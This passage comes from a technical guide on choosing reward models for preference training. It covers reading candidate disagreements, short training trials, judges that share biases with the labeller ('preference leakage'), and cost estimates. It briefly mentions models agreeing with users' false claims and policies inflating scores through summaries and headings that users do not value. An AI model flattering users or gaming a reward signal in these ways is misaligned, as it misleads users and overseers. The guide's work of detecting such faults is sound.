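Someone should also read a sample of the pairs on which the candidates disagree, to see what kinds of mistakes each one makes. If 5% of the disagreements involve a particular fault, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, someone who reads 60 pairs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. The sample should also include prompts on contested topics, because the developer has to decide which answers to prefer there.

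For best-of-N or DPO, it also helps to read the answer each candidate scores highest among the 16 for a prompt, because overrated answers are more common among these top-scored ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies this problem for best-of-N by comparing score rank with true quality within a fixed pool of answers. The top-scored answers may also reveal faults that both candidates share, which won't appear among their disagreements.

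### Small training trials

Each remaining candidate should briefly train a copy of the policy, with the method and settings planned for the full run. Repeating each trial with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

Short trials can rank reward models wrongly. Wang and colleagues tracked the gap between the score from the original reward model and the average score from two stronger ones. Over steps 20 to 30, their forecast ranked six edited reward models by the change in this gap almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.94). By step 200, the order had largely reversed (correlation −0.77), though the three real replacements kept their order.

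The policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that made headings less valuable. A developer who chooses a reward model because it rewards formatting less may therefore need a longer trial. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking how far the policy drifts and recalculating the covariance at a later checkpoint.

### An evaluator unrelated to the labeller

The developer then has to evaluate the trained policies, and using a judge from the labeller's model family can make the result circular. Suppose both the labeller and the judge favour closing summaries, which users don't care about. Training raises the share of answers with a summary from 20% to 80%, and when only one of two answers has a summary, the judge picks that answer 60% of the time. The trained policy would win 56% of comparisons against the original without being any better. In a comparison of several labellers,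 the one whose biases best match the judge's would have an unfair advantage.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model favors a student model trained on its data. They trained two copies of a student model, each on data from a different language model, then had both language models judge the students. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other model does, the average is 50%, and the score is 20% because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

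| Relation between data source and judge | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Same family, closely related versions | Fine-tuning on its answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | Fine-tuning on its answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on its preference labels | 5.2% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference labelling, but the effect is fairly small and comes from a single student model, Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as labellers. In the fine-tuning tests, the effect almost disappeared when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. But a bias of a few percent could determine which of two close candidates is chosen.

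A judge can also be related to a reward model indirectly, through the training labels. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels, like several of those by Malik and colleagues, has learned GPT-4o's preferences even if it is built on Llama, so a GPT judge isn't independent of it. Safer evaluators include programs that check answers, people who don't know which policy wrote each response, and judges from a model family that wasn't used for labelling. In a test on human-labelled comparisons, Li and colleagues found that prompting alone did not reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias towards related models. Calibrating the judge on held-out examples cut their measure of that bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

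### What the steps cost

This table assumes two finalists that disagree on 20% of pairs, and five minutes for each human judgement.

| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Sample 16 answers to each of 1,500 prompts | 24,000 answers |
| Score them with both candidates, then check spread and length | 48,000 scores |
| Label 270 disagreements and 100 random pairs | 31 hours of human work |
| Read 60 disagreements | 5 hours |
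| Run three short trials per candidate | 86 GPU-hours for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters |
| Compare two trained policies on 500 prompts, in both orders | 1,000 calls to a judge |

The estimate for the trials comes from Wang and colleagues' main experiment, where each 200-step run took about 14 GPU-hours. All their sampling, scoring and reward-model training took under 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning. Most of Dou and colleagues' PPO runs were much larger, using 32 GPUs for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours each. Checks that rule out even one candidate can therefore save more compute than they use.

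A developer can first use a leaderboard to shorten the list at no cost, as long as the cut-off is loose. In the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, a cut-off of 40 on RewardBench 2 would have removed the two worst reward models and kept every one from the policy's lineage that worked well. A cut-off of 70 would have kept only two reward models, both among the least useful for that policy. The cut-off can be stricter for best-of-N, where rank predicts results better.
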